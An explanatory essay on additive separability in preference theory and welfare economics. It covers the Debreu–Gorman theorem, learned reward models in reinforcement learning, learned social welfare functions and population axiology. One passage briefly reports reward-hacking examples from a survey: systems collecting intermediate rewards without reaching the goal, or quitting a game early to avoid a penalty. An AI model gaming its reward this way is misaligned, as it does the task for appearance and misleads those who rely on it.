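# Additive Separability in Welfare Functions and Learned Rewards

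## When value can be written as a sum

A measure of value is additively separable when the value of a whole equals a sum of terms, each of which depends on only one part of the whole. The parts can be goods in a shopping basket, people in a society, days in a life or steps in a task. Much of economics relies on sums of this kind. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to decisions with several criteria, give as examples expected utility (a sum over possible states of the world), discounted utility (a sum over dates) and some well-known measures of inequality (sums over people). Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, also adds up rewards over a sequence of steps.

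Every such sum assumes that a part contributes the same amount whatever surrounds it. This is sometimes false, because a left shoe is worth little without the right one. In the early 1960s, economists and psychologists worked out when value can be written as a sum. They began with rankings, because "this flat has a value of 29" means nothing until somebody connects the 29 with a choice. They asked whether, given only a person's ranking of wholes, they could assign numbers to the parts so that the totals came out in the same order.

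### Separability and interaction

In *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences*, the economist Bergstrom describes a commuter who ranks weekly bundles of cars, bicycles and gasoline. She prefers a car to a bicycle if she has ten gallons of gasoline, but prefers the bicycle if she has none. Her ranking of cars against bicycles therefore depends on how much gasoline she has.

A group of parts is *separable* if the ranking of its possible states never depends on the parts outside it. Split a whole into a group M and the rest, and write ≽ for "at least as good as". M is separable if, for any two of its states a and b, whenever (a, c) ≽ (b, c) for one state c of the rest, (a, d) ≽ (b, d) for every other state d. Bergstrom proves that M is separable exactly when it can be given its own score, f(a), such that the value of the whole can be calculated from that score and the state of the rest. The commuter's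 group {cars, bicycles} is not separable, so it has no such score.

Value can be written as a sum only if every group of parts is separable, not just each part alone. The textbook chapter *Separability* gives the example of a tenant who cares about the size, location and rent of a flat. Among flats at £500 a month she ranks 50 m² in the centre above 40 m² at the beach, but among flats at £400 she ranks them the other way round, so the pair {size, location} is not separable. Each attribute can still be separable on its own if she always prefers a lower rent, a bigger flat and one particular location when the other two attributes are fixed. The chapter calls the condition on single parts weak separability and the condition on every group strong separability.

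A ranking is *additively separable*, or additive for short, if some function of the form

V(x₁, …, xₙ) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

puts the wholes in the right order. Any weights are already inside the vᵢ. Such a sum makes every group separable, since the terms for the parts that two options share cancel from both sides of the comparison.

When a sum fails, the culprit is an *interaction*, the amount by which the effect of one part changes when another part changes. A small example, which the online tutorial *tutoriel utilite* takes from the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, concerns two dinners. A diner who dislikes repetition ranks fish today and chicken tomorrow first, then chicken and fish, then fish twice, then chicken twice. Give these the values 3, 2, 1 and 0:

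| | Chicken tomorrow | Fish tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Fish today | 3 | 1 |
| Chicken today | 0 | 2 |
| Gain from fish today instead of chicken | +3 | −1 |

The interaction is the difference between the two differences in the bottom row, −1 − 3 = −4. For parts with states a, a′ and b, b′ the general formula is

[V(a′, b′) − V(a, b′)] − [V(a′, b) − V(a, b)].

If V is a sum, each bracket equals v₁(a′) − v₁(a) and the interaction is zero everywhere. In the dinner table, the gain changes sign, so replacing the numbers with others in the same order could not make the interaction zero. Interactions also produce what philosophers call an organic unity, a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts.

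### The Debreu–Gorman theorem

A sum makes every group separable. The surprising direction is the reverse one, which Gérard Debreu (1960), in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, established and the economist W. M. Gorman strengthened in 1968. The psychologist's version in Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, is the cleanest. Take a ranking that is complete (it compares any two options) and transitive. Suppose further that

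- at least three parts matter, in the sense that a change in that part alone sometimes makes an option better or worse;
- the ranking is continuous, so that a small enough change in either of two options never reverses a strict preference between them;
- the domain is rich: the possible states of each part form a connected space, one without gaps, such as amounts of money or hours of sleep, and every combination of states is a possible option.

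Then a continuous additive representation exists if and only if, whenever two options have the same state in some part, replacing that state in both with any other does not change their order. Repeating this substitution part by part gives strong separability.

The proof is long, but its core is a way of building a ruler. Take three parts at starting levels a₀, b₀ and c₀, and give that option the value 0. Improve the first part slightly, to a₁, and call the improvement one unit. Because the domain has no gaps, there are levels b₁ and c₁ that are worth exactly as much:

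(a₁, b₀, c₀) ~ (a₀, b₁, c₀) ~ (a₀, b₀, c₁),

where ~ means "exactly as good as". The first and last of these options share b₀. Separability allows a switch to b₁ on both sides, which gives (a₁, b₁, c₀) ~ (a₀, b₁, c₁). By the same argument every option with two one-unit improvements ties with every other, so "two units" is a consistent notion. Now let a₂ be the level of the first part that is worth two units on its own, and b₂ the same for the second part.

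For the units to add consistently, (a₂, b₁, c₀) must tie with (a₁, b₂, c₀), since each totals three units. We can show that they tie by using the third part. Since (a₂, b₀, c₀) ~ (a₁, b₀, c₁), raising the second part on both sides gives (a₂, b₁, c₀) ~ (a₁, b₁, c₁). Since (a₀, b₂, c₀) ~ (a₀, b₁, c₁), raising the first part on both sides gives (a₁, b₂, c₀) ~ (a₁, b₁, c₁). Both options tie with (a₁, b₁, c₁), so they tie with each other. The construction continues to higher totals, then repeats with smaller units, and continuity determines the remaining values.

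The terms of the sum are unique except for their common unit and their zero points. Bergstrom shows that if two sums represent the same continuous ranking, each term of the second equals the matching term of the first multiplied by a positive number, the same for every term, plus a constant that can differ between terms.

### Two parts, and groups that overlap

With only two parts, there is no third part to make the detour through, so the equality of 2 + 1 and 1 + 2 must be assumed separately. This assumption is the *Thomsen condition*. In the notation above, if (a₂, b₀) ~ (a₀, b₂) and (a₁, b₀) ~ (a₀, b₁), then (a₂, b₁) ~ (a₁, b₂), and likewise for any other levels in the same pattern. It is named after G. Thomsen, who first proved the underlying fact of plane geometry. On a chart with one part on each axis, curves can be drawn to join equally good options. A sum exists when one can stretch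 and squeeze the two axes until all the curves become parallel straight lines, and the Thomsen condition makes this possible. Wakker confirms that separability, continuity and this condition are together necessary and sufficient when exactly two parts matter.

Bergstrom's counterexample shows that the condition cannot be dropped. Let U = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂², for quantities that are never negative. More of either good is always better, so each good is separable. The bundles (1, 1) and (3, 0) both score 3, and (3, 2) and (8, 1) both score 17. If a sum reproduced this ranking, adding the two equalities and cancelling common terms would force (1, 2) to tie with (8, 0), but U gives them different scores, 7 and 8.

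Adding a third part does not always make separability enough to guarantee the Thomsen condition. Gonzales, in *Additive Utility Without Solvability on All Components*, constructs a ranking with two continuous parts and a third that takes only two values, where separability holds throughout but the Thomsen condition fails. Deriving the condition from separability requires a third part with enough levels to match the steps in the other two.

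Gorman found that establishing strong separability takes far fewer checks than it seems to. Ten parts form 1,022 groups, leaving out the empty group and the whole, but the separability of some groups implies that of others. Keeney (1976) sets out Gorman's result in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*. If two separable groups overlap and neither contains the other, then their union, their intersection, what remains of each after removing the other, and those two remainders together are also separable. For example, with three parts A, B and C, if {A, B} and {B, C} are separable, then so are all the other groups, {A}, {B}, {C} and {A, C}. For ten parts, establishing that the nine neighbouring pairs, {1, 2}, {2, 3} and so on up to {9, 10}, are separable is enough to show that value can be written as a full sum.

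A few conditions that look harmless can force a social ranking to be additive. In *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, Mongin and Pivato (2015) consider a table whose rows are people and whose columns are possible states of the world. Suppose the social ranking respects each person's ranking of her own row, respects a ranking of distributions within each column, and always counts a higher number in a cell as better. Because rows and columns cross, the ranking must then be a sum over all the cells, given continuity and a suitable domain. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) uses a similar pair of conditions, one over risky states and one over individuals, and also derives additivity in both directions without assuming expected utility theory. Mongin and Pivato remark that their own result can be read as a characterization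 of additive rankings or, if one accepts the conditions but dislikes the sum, as an impossibility theorem.

*Notes on separable preferences* (1984) contains examples in which Gorman's overlap theorem fails because the groups are separable only in a nonstrict sense, meaning that what is outside a group can turn a preference within it into indifference but can't reverse it. For someone who uses gasoline only for driving, for example, more of it is better with a car and makes no difference without one. Anyone who applies the theorem has to check that preferences within each group stay strict under all conditions outside it, including unusual ones.

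### When the parts come in levels

The rich domain sounds like a technicality, and for money or time it mostly is. For parts that come in a few levels it matters a good deal. Gonzales, in *Additive Utility Without Restricted Solvability on Every Components*, gives a ranking over two parts with four levels each. Divided by three, which leaves the order as it was, the scores are:

| First part \ second part | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
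|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 |

The numbers rise along every row and down every column, so both parts are separable. The Thomsen condition also holds, trivially, because the table has no ties in the pattern to which it applies. But no sum fits the table, as three of its ties show: (0, 3) and (1, 1) tie at 3, (1, 0) and (0, 2) tie at 2, and (2, 2) and (3, 0) tie at 8. Writing each tie as an equation between sums, adding the three equations and cancelling gives a tie between (2, 3) and (3, 1), but their values in the table are 9 and 10.

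Further cancellation conditions can rule out such cases, but there are infinitely many of them, so Wakker points out that there is no straightforward way to test them all. For a finite table, it is easier to check by computer whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution. Wakker also criticizes the continuity assumption. Taken alone, it is purely technical, and no observation could contradict it. Combined with the other conditions, it can have empirical content, and Wakker gives an example in which the data contradict the conditions as a set but no single one of them. It is therefore safe to infer that separable preferences are additive when there are three or more quantities that vary smoothly, but the theorem does not guarantee this for a list of yes-or-no features.

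### Ten numbers or a thousand

Analysts often use the sum anyway, with good reason, because it leaves far fewer values to estimate. Ten yes-or-no features have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If the value of "no to everything" is set at zero, a model that allows every possible interaction has 1,023 free values, while a sum has ten weights. Allowing interactions only between pairs gives 10 + 45 = 55 values to estimate.

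The saving in questions is just as large. If the value is a sum, an interviewer can ask whether somebody prefers a lower rent with everything else fixed, and the answer holds for every flat. Otherwise, each answer covers only the flats in the question. A sum also predicts the values of combinations nobody has looked at. The values of eleven combinations (none of the features, then each one alone) determine the other 1,013. These predictions are often wrong, but a few hundred data points can't determine 1,023 unknowns without some assumption.

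Bouyssou and Pirlot answer the charge that additivity is arbitrary by arguing that the analyst chooses the functions vᵢ so that the sum works, and that a simple model suits the limited abilities of the people who have to use it. The first argument is sound but limited, because choosing each vᵢ freely removes some interactions but could not remove the one in the dinner table.

### Redescription

Another way to restore the sum is *redescription*, which means describing an event in enough detail that its surroundings become part of it. For example, we can describe the diner's dinner tomorrow as "the same as today" or "different from today". The ranking, from best to worst, is then fish today and a different dinner tomorrow, chicken and different, fish and same, chicken and same. Giving two points for a different dinner and one for fish today reproduces this ranking.

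Adding variety to the list of attributes can be an honest discovery, since the diner may have cared about variety all along and valued chicken and fish only as means to it. *Separability* proposes a general rule that if a person's preferences over a list of attributes are not separable, the list does not capture everything the person basically wants. On that view, failing to write the preferences as a sum is a reason to look for better attributes, and people who look often find some.

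If we are free to choose the features, we can write any strict ranking of 1,024 options as a sum over ten of them. To do this, we number the options from 0 for the worst to 1,023 for the best and write each number in binary. The ten binary digits are ten yes-or-no features, and adding them with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 reproduces the ranking. This sum is uninformative because the definitions of the features already contain all the information about the ranking. Mongin and Pivato warn against a milder version of this. They write that an analyst who combines several attributes into one settles part of the aggregation (the turning of many separate values into one) by definition, when it should be explicit in the axioms.

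The claim that value is additive could be wrong only if someone fixes the parts before looking at the ranking, or at least describes them in terms that make sense without it. "Different from yesterday" easily meets this condition, but "has a 1 in the seventh binary digit of its rank" does not, because it refers to the ranking itself. Most disputed cases fall between these two.

### Ranking and scale

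Everything so far concerns only order. The theorem gives a sum that ranks wholes correctly, but any increasing transformation of that sum gives the same ranking. For example, the product xy, for positive x and y, is not a sum, and its interaction over the levels 1 and 9 is 81 − 9 − 9 + 1 = 64. Its logarithm, log x + log y, is a sum and has no interaction. As Bouyssou and Pirlot say, the two functions are equivalent for ranking sure outcomes, but not once the numbers have to yield expected utilities or measure differences in preference.

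A choice between a gamble and a sure thing shows why. The gamble is an even chance of (1, 1) or (9, 9), and the sure thing is (4, 4). The average product is (1 + 81)/2 = 41 for the gamble and 16 for the sure thing, so someone who maximizes it takes the gamble. The average sum of natural logarithms is (0 + 4.39)/2 = 2.20 for the gamble and 2.77 for the sure thing, so someone who maximizes that average declines the gamble.

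Keeney calls a group preferentially independent if the ranking of its *sure* states never depends on the rest, which is separability as defined above, and utility independent if the same holds for *gambles* over its states. Utility independence is the stronger condition, but it still does not guarantee a sum, because it also allows products. With y fixed at any positive level, the product xy ranks gambles over x in the same way. For a sum to rank gambles too, only the separate odds on each part can matter, not how the parts are combined. For example, an even chance of (1, 1) or (9, 9) gives each part a fifty-fifty chance of 1 or 9, and so does an even chance of (1, 9) or (9, 1). The sum ln x + ln y values both gambles at about 2.20, while the product xy values the first at 41 and the second at 9. A person who cares whether good things arrive together therefore has no additive utility in this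 sense, even if her ranking of sure outcomes is separable.

Debreu's 1960 paper considers three possible sources of a meaningful numerical scale: choices among gambles, how often someone chooses one thing over another, and independent parts that trade off against each other. The same theorem of geometry applies to all three, but it does not imply that the three scales agree for a given person.

### Rewards and learned rewards

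In reinforcement learning, scale matters at every step because training pushes a system toward the highest *average* reward over uncertain outcomes. A separable ranking of outcomes is therefore not enough to train on, and someone must also supply numbers whose averages are right.

A *state* describes the system's situation at one step, and the system uses it to pick an action. The *reward* is the number the system receives for one step or one answer. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a sequence of steps. Later rewards are often discounted, which makes the return r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. A *Markov reward* depends only on the current step. The reward hypothesis is the claim that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected value of such a sum.

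Designers used to write reward functions by hand, and often still do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of how this goes wrong, such as systems that collect intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, or quit a game early to avoid a penalty. In *learning from human feedback*, people instead judge the system's behaviour, typically by saying which of two samples is better. A *reward model* is trained on such judgments, from humans or other machines, to predict reward. The system then trains with those predictions as its reward.

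To get from comparisons to numbers, developers commonly use the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each option a score R and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))).

If the scores are equal, A wins half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, it wins about 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88 per cent. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

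This is the second of Debreu's three sources, the frequency of choice, but training uses the resulting numbers as if they came from the first, choices among gambles. The two sources can give different numbers. Suppose judges prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to one with it 95 per cent of the time, but prefer a correct drug dose to a subtly wrong one only 60 per cent of the time, because many of them miss the error. The model then assigns a reward gap of 2.94 to the spelling and 0.41 to the dose. It ranks both pairs correctly, but a system that maximizes average reward will accept a wrong dose to avoid a spelling mistake.

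## A welfare function learned from a policymaker's decisions

A *welfare function* combines the utilities of several people (numbers for how well off each person is) into one value for the group. Officials who close schools or ration ventilators rarely write one down, but their decisions may follow one. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, study how to recover such a function from past decisions. Their motivating example is the Covid-19 pandemic, when closing schools raised the utility of medically vulnerable people and probably lowered that of students and parents. If health officials were roughly maximizing some welfare function, knowing it would reveal their priorities, and others could apply it to new dilemmas.

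### Fitting a power mean

Each possible decision gives a list of positive utilities, u₁ to u_d, for d people. In the first of two learning tasks, the learner sees such lists together with the policymaker's welfare score for each. In the second it sees only pairs of lists and which of the two the policymaker preferred. The second task is closer to real life, since officials leave behind choices and not scores. In both, the learner has to pick a *weighted power mean*:

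M = (w₁u₁^p + … + w_d u_d^p)^(1/p) if p ≠ 0,

M = u₁^w₁ × … × u_d^w_d if p = 0.

The weights wᵢ are never negative and add up to 1. The exponent p sets the attitude to inequality. Suppose two people with equal weights can have either (1, 12) or (5, 5). At p = 1 the power mean is the ordinary average, which is higher for the unequal option (6.5 against 5). At p = 0 it is the geometric mean, which is higher for the equal option (5 against about 3.5). As p falls towards −∞, the mean approaches the level of the worst-off person, and as p rises towards ∞, it approaches that of the best-off.

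Pardeshi and colleagues prove how the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows with the number of people:

| What the learner sees | Weights known | Weights unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare scores | no growth with d | d log d |
| Comparisons without errors | log d | d log d |
| Comparisons, each wrong with probability ρ | log d / (1 − 2ρ)² | d log d / (1 − 2ρ)² |
| Comparisons, with more errors on close calls | no growth with d | d log d |

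The last row measures error by a smoother quantity than the share of wrong answers, so it is not really better than the second. Mistakes in the data raise the bound slowly at first and then steeply. The bound rises by a factor of about 1.6 if one comparison in ten is wrong, and by a factor of 25 if four in ten are.

When the weights are known, the learner only has to find p. For any pair of options, the policymaker's answer can flip fewer than 2d times as p runs from −∞ to ∞, because the equation setting the two means equal has a limited number of solutions. A set of n comparisons therefore divides the range of p into at most about 2dn intervals, and every p within an interval gives the same answers. The log d appears because the data a learner needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates it has to tell apart.

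With enough data, these guarantees ensure that the learned function makes few more mistakes than the best power mean would. If even the best power mean fits the policymaker's decisions badly, the learned function will too, although the guarantees still hold.

The researchers used data from a US nonprofit whose volunteers carry donated food to hundreds of recipient organizations. An earlier project had fitted a utility function for each of 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers and dispatchers, from eight features such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last donation. The utilities are therefore realistic, but the policymaker is simulated. The researchers chose a p and a set of weights, computed the welfare of each option, added noise, and checked whether the learner could recover p and the weights. With scores generated at p = 2.72, its estimates of both improved with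 more data and less noise. With comparisons generated at p = −1.62, its estimates of the weights also improved, but its estimates of p varied more, possibly because changing a negative p alters the predictions less. These results show that the method can recover a power mean from decisions generated by one, but nobody has yet shown that the nonprofit's staff decide this way.

### Where the power means come from

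For any finite p, ranking options by their power mean is the same as ranking them by a sum of one term per person. The outer exponent 1/p preserves the order of the inner sum when p is positive and reverses it when p is negative, in which case each term takes a minus sign. When p = 0, taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Choosing this family therefore assumes that the ranking is separable between people.

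The converse takes a few lines. Suppose at least three people matter, more utility is always better, and the policymaker's ranking is continuous and separable. By the Debreu–Gorman theorem it has the form g₁(u₁) + … + g_d(u_d). Suppose also that the unit of measurement is irrelevant, so that multiplying everybody's utility by the same positive number b never changes a comparison. The sum of the terms gᵢ(buᵢ) then represents the same ranking. Two sums that represent one ranking can differ only in their common unit and their zero points, so

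gᵢ(bu) = α(b)gᵢ(u) + βᵢ(b).

If the gᵢ are smooth, differentiating both sides with respect to u gives b·gᵢ′(bu) = α(b)·gᵢ′(u). Multiplying utility by b therefore multiplies the slope by α(b)/b, for every person and every starting level. Only power functions have this property, so gᵢ′(u) = cᵢu^(p−1), where p is the same for everyone because α(b) is. Integrating gives cᵢu^p/p, or cᵢ log u when p = 0, and rescaling the cᵢ to add up to 1 gives the weighted power means.

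Pardeshi and colleagues defend the family as the only one that satisfies reasonable axioms, and name monotonicity, symmetry and scale invariance as examples. Those three alone do not single it out, because they also allow a rule that weights people by their rank, which separability excludes.

*Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare* calls additive separability a heavy-handed axiom and derives the power means from weaker axioms instead. This makes the family harder to reject, but the resulting rankings are just as separable. Anyone who thinks a policymaker may reasonably violate separability must therefore also reject one of the weaker axioms. The paper also limits p to at most 1 for welfare, but the simulated policymaker has p = 2.72. With equal weights, that policymaker scores (1, 3) at about 2.4 and (2, 2) at 2, and so would favor transfers from poorer people to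 richer ones.

### A policymaker whom no power mean fits

Suppose A and B can have either (1, 12) or (5, 5), and the choice does not affect a third person, C. The policymaker gives weight 3 to the worst-off person, 2 to the middle person and 1 to the best-off person.

| C's level | A and B get (1, 12) | A and B get (5, 5) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3×1 + 2×1 + 1×12 = 17 | 3×1 + 2×5 + 1×5 = 18 | (5, 5) |
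| 20 | 3×1 + 2×12 + 1×20 = 47 | 3×5 + 2×5 + 1×20 = 45 | (1, 12) |

The ranking flips when C's level changes, even though the choice does not affect C. B's 12 counts double when C is at 20, because it is then the middle level, but only once when C is at 1, because it is then the top level.

The geometric mean prefers (5, 5) both times, since 1 × 12 is less than 5 × 5 and C's level multiplies both sides equally. At any other finite p, C's term is the same in both sums and cancels, whatever the weights, so C's level cannot change the ranking. The two extremes fail as well, because the minimum ties when C is at 1 and the maximum ties when C is at 20. A learner confined to power means will therefore get at least one of the two comparisons wrong, however much data it has. Pardeshi and colleagues concede that imitating a policymaker with a misspecified model raises ethical questions, but argue that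 restricting the family to power means lowers the risk. For this policymaker, the restriction causes the misspecification. They name broader families as future work.

Rank-weighted rules like these are called generalized Gini welfare functions, after the Gini index of inequality. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) report a result that requires separability only among distributions in which everybody keeps the same place in the order from worst-off to best-off. The other conditions are continuity, equal treatment of persons, approval of any gain that leaves nobody worse off, approval of transfers from richer to poorer, and indifference to the unit and zero point of the utility scale. With three or more people, the only rules that meet all these conditions are rank-weighted sums whose weights never increase from worst-off to best-off.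 If the ranking has to be indifferent only to the unit, rank-weighted versions of power means are also possible.

Such a rule need not have more parameters than a weighted power mean, since it has one weight per rank instead of one per person. But it needs more information about each decision. As d'Aspremont and Gevers point out, separability means an observer doesn't have to settle exactly who belongs to the society, as long as everyone with an interest in the decision is included. By contrast, the policymaker with weights 3, 2 and 1 has to find out how well off C is before deciding anything about A and B.

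Economists already use rank-weighted welfare to choose policies. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025) describes Kitagawa and Tetenov's approach, which ranks people from 0 (worst-off) to 1 (best-off) and integrates utility times a weight ω(t) over the ranks t. For the standard Gini function, ω(t) = 2(1 − t), so the weight falls linearly from 2 to 0. The analyst supplies these weights, whereas Pardeshi and colleagues' learner would have to infer them.

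### Triage and other extensions

Triage departs further from the power means. Hospitals normally give priority to the sickest patients, but in a crisis many guidelines give it to those most likely to survive. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) cites New York's ventilator guidelines and Italian advice on intensive-care beds during the Covid-19 pandemic as examples.

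A simple switch between the two rules can contradict itself. Suppose one ventilator is available for two patients with survival chances of 0.2 and 0.6, and it multiplies the chance of whoever gets it by 1.5. The hospital maximizes the average chance in a crisis, when welfare is below 0.4, and the lowest chance otherwise. If it maximizes the average, it treats the stronger patient, and the average is then 0.55, which is too high to count as a crisis. If it maximizes the lowest chance, it treats the weaker patient, and the lowest chance is then 0.3, which does count as a crisis, so it should have maximized the average.

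Echenique and colleagues remove the contradiction by requiring that the welfare level which selects the rule be the level which the rule then produces. In their simplest version, welfare v is (1 − v) times the average plus v times the minimum, which solves to

v = average / (1 + average − minimum).

This rule is not separable either. Suppose A and B have survival chances of either (0.2, 0.8) or (0.4, 0.4). If C's chance is 0.1, the unequal option scores higher, 0.29 to 0.25, because C is the worst-off either way and only the average differs. If C's chance is 0.9, the equal option scores higher, 0.49 to 0.44. The rule also violates the other condition in the derivation, indifference to the unit, since halving everybody's chances can change the ranking. So the pandemic decisions that Pardeshi and colleagues use as motivation may be among those that power means fit worst.

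Most later work has nevertheless stayed close to the power means. *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses them as its general family for judging voting rules. *FLIGHT* (2025), on where to place facilities, starts from them but allows more general learned functions.

Even a policymaker who knows the right welfare function may lack the data to apply it. Suppose one candidate would give half the voters a utility of 10 and the other half 0, while another would give everyone 5. The average is the same, so only a more egalitarian rule would rank the second candidate higher. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) proves, for a model in which utilities are linear in the candidates' features, that one comparison per voter is enough to find a candidate with nearly the highest average utility, but not to estimate how much utility varies between voters. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*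 (2026), a survey of methods for training AI on many people's judgments, two comparisons per person are enough to estimate this variation under mild conditions, which makes it possible to maximize any welfare function. Developers who collect only one comparison from each person are therefore limited to something like the plain sum, even if they would prefer a more egalitarian rule.

### Harsanyi's theorem

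The argument for separability so far rests on its plausibility. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived it from other assumptions. Suppose the policymaker and each individual rank lotteries over outcomes by expected utility. Suppose also that the policymaker is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Then the policymaker's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

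D'Aspremont and Gevers give a short proof. By the second condition, the social value of a lottery depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. Tossing a coin between two lotteries gives a list halfway between their two lists and, since the policymaker also maximizes expected utility, a social value halfway between their two values. A function that behaves this way for every mixture is linear, so it is a weighted sum plus a constant. The theorem alone allows zero or negative weights. Making them positive requires assuming that the policymaker favours whatever benefits somebody and harms nobody, and making them equal requires assuming that the policymaker treats everybody's utility the same way.

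The weighted sum is hard to avoid just by giving up expected utility theory. In their result on people and states of the world, Mongin and Pivato don't assume expected utility, but derive both it and the weighted sum once they add the assumption that rankings do not depend on which state occurs.

The theorem doesn't specify what the utilities measure. Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980), in *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism*, suppose that each person has a true level of wellbeing, B. The utility that describes choices under risk may be some curved function g(B), and the theorem then yields a sum of g(B) rather than B. To get the plain sum, they have to assume that the policymaker knows the wellbeing scale only up to its unit and zero point, which they call arbitrary. Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, compares Harsanyi's theorem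 with one by Harvey, which gives a weighted sum of utilities that measure how strongly people prefer one outcome to another. Hosoya proves that the two kinds of utility coincide where both theorems apply. Since the two kinds seem unrelated, Hosoya concludes that one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than it looks.

### Diamond's coin

Those objections concern what to add up. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the adding itself. In d'Aspremont and Gevers's version, a policymaker has one unit of utility to give to one of two twins. It can go to the first twin for certain, or the policymaker can toss a fair coin for it. A third decision gives a unit to both twins on heads and nothing to either on tails. The last three columns use rank weights of 2 for the worse-off twin and 1 for the better-off:

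| Decision | Heads | Tails | Expected sum | Ranked before the toss | Ranked after the toss | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First twin gets it | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss for it | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Both or neither | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The expected sum ranks all three equally. Many people think the toss is better than the certain gift because it gives both twins a chance. This preference violates expected utility theory when the theory is applied to society as a whole. Under that theory, if it does not matter which twin gets the unit, it should not matter whether tails gives it to the first twin or the second.

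Harsanyi replies that expected utility should govern both private life and moral judgment. After the toss, one twin has the unit and the other has nothing, just as with the certain gift. This argument is persuasive if only final results count, which Diamond denies.

A second reply is to redescribe the outcomes. If having had a fair chance is a good, we can add it to what the losing twin receives, and the toss then has the higher sum. However, d'Aspremont and Gevers define a consequence as everything that matters except the evaluation process itself, and a fair procedure is close to being part of that process. The redescribed outcome also refers to what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way, so the two results of the toss are no longer independent parts.

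Others accept the objection and change the rule. Epstein and Segal compute each person's expected utility and then combine the results with a quadratic function, which favours the toss. Ben-Porath and colleagues average a ranking made before the toss with one made after it, as in the last column. The average puts "both or neither" first, then the toss, then the certain gift. D'Aspremont and Gevers think this order matches many people's intuitions, and no single method seems able to produce it. But the averaged rule is not separable between states of the world, because how good it is to favour the second twin under tails now depends on who would have won under heads.

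### Whether C should count

For welfare, separability means that people whose welfare is the same under both options have no influence on the choice between them. Ng (2000), in *From separability to unweighted sum*, finds the case for separability compelling and argues that combining it with another axiom, which Ng describes as individualist, leads to the unweighted sum of utilities. A further axiom is needed because, as Blackorby and colleagues show, separability and equal treatment of persons lead only to a sum of φ(uᵢ), where φ can be any increasing function.

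If φ flattens as utility rises, the view is *prioritarian*, which means a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A prioritarian can be strongly averse to inequality and still ignore C, because the importance of helping A depends on how badly off A is, not on whether others are better off. An *egalitarian* thinks the comparison with others matters in itself. If inequality is a relation between people, no term that depends on one person alone can measure it, and C's level is relevant even if the decision doesn't affect C.

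The egalitarian still has to say how C matters, and the worked examples give opposite answers. With weights 3, 2 and 1, C's wealth leads the policymaker to leave A at 1 while the others have 12 and 20, which is a strange result for a view that objects to inequality. In the triage example, C's being well off counts in favour of the equal option. Prioritarianism avoids this choice and explains much of what people dislike about inequality, so it is the safer default when C is a stranger to A and B. It is less convincing when all three live in the same community and C's wealth affects A's standing, unless the utilities already include that effect.

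Survey evidence on these judgments mostly concerns the shape of φ. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked a representative sample of 2,068 British adults how valuable it is to raise somebody's life satisfaction by one point from different starting levels on a scale of 0 to 10. They set the value of the step from 2 to 3 at 100. The median answer was 80 for the step from 4 to 5, 60 for 7 to 8 and 49 for 9 to 10. Fitting a sum of powers to the answers gives an exponent of 0.52, so social welfare is roughly the sum of the square roots of people's life satisfaction.

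The survey assumes separability, so it cannot test it. Respondents saw how life satisfaction is distributed in Britain, but the question let the value of a step depend only on where the person starts. A test could ask the same people to choose between (1, 12) and (5, 5) twice, with C at a different level each time, and count how many switch.

Even the exponent is uncertain. About a fifth of respondents said the questions made no sense at all, and their answers showed no aversion to inequality. Layard and Oparina compare their result with a study by Cooper and colleagues, who offered 300 British adults gambles between levels of life satisfaction. If raising somebody's life satisfaction from 2 to 4 is worth 100, an increase from 8 to 10 is worth more than 50 based on the direct questions, but only between about 2 and 13 based on the gambles. These values correspond to a power mean with a p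 of about 0.5 for the direct questions and between −0.8 and −2.3 for the gambles.

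## Adding new people to a population

The welfare functions discussed so far rank outcomes for a fixed group of people. But some decisions, such as whether a couple has a child or how much a government spends on prenatal care, affect how many people there will be. Comparing their outcomes requires an *axiology*, a theory of which outcomes are better than others, that can rank populations of different sizes. Welfare here means how good a person's whole life is, and a life has zero welfare if it is exactly as good for the person as a life without any experiences.

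*Total utilitarianism* adds up everybody's welfare. *Average utilitarianism* divides that total by the number of people. *Critical-level utilitarianism* subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding the results, so a new person improves the outcome only if her welfare is above that level. The total and critical-level views are sums with one term per person, but the average view is not, because each person's contribution to the average depends on how many others there are and how well off they are.

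### The Egyptology objection

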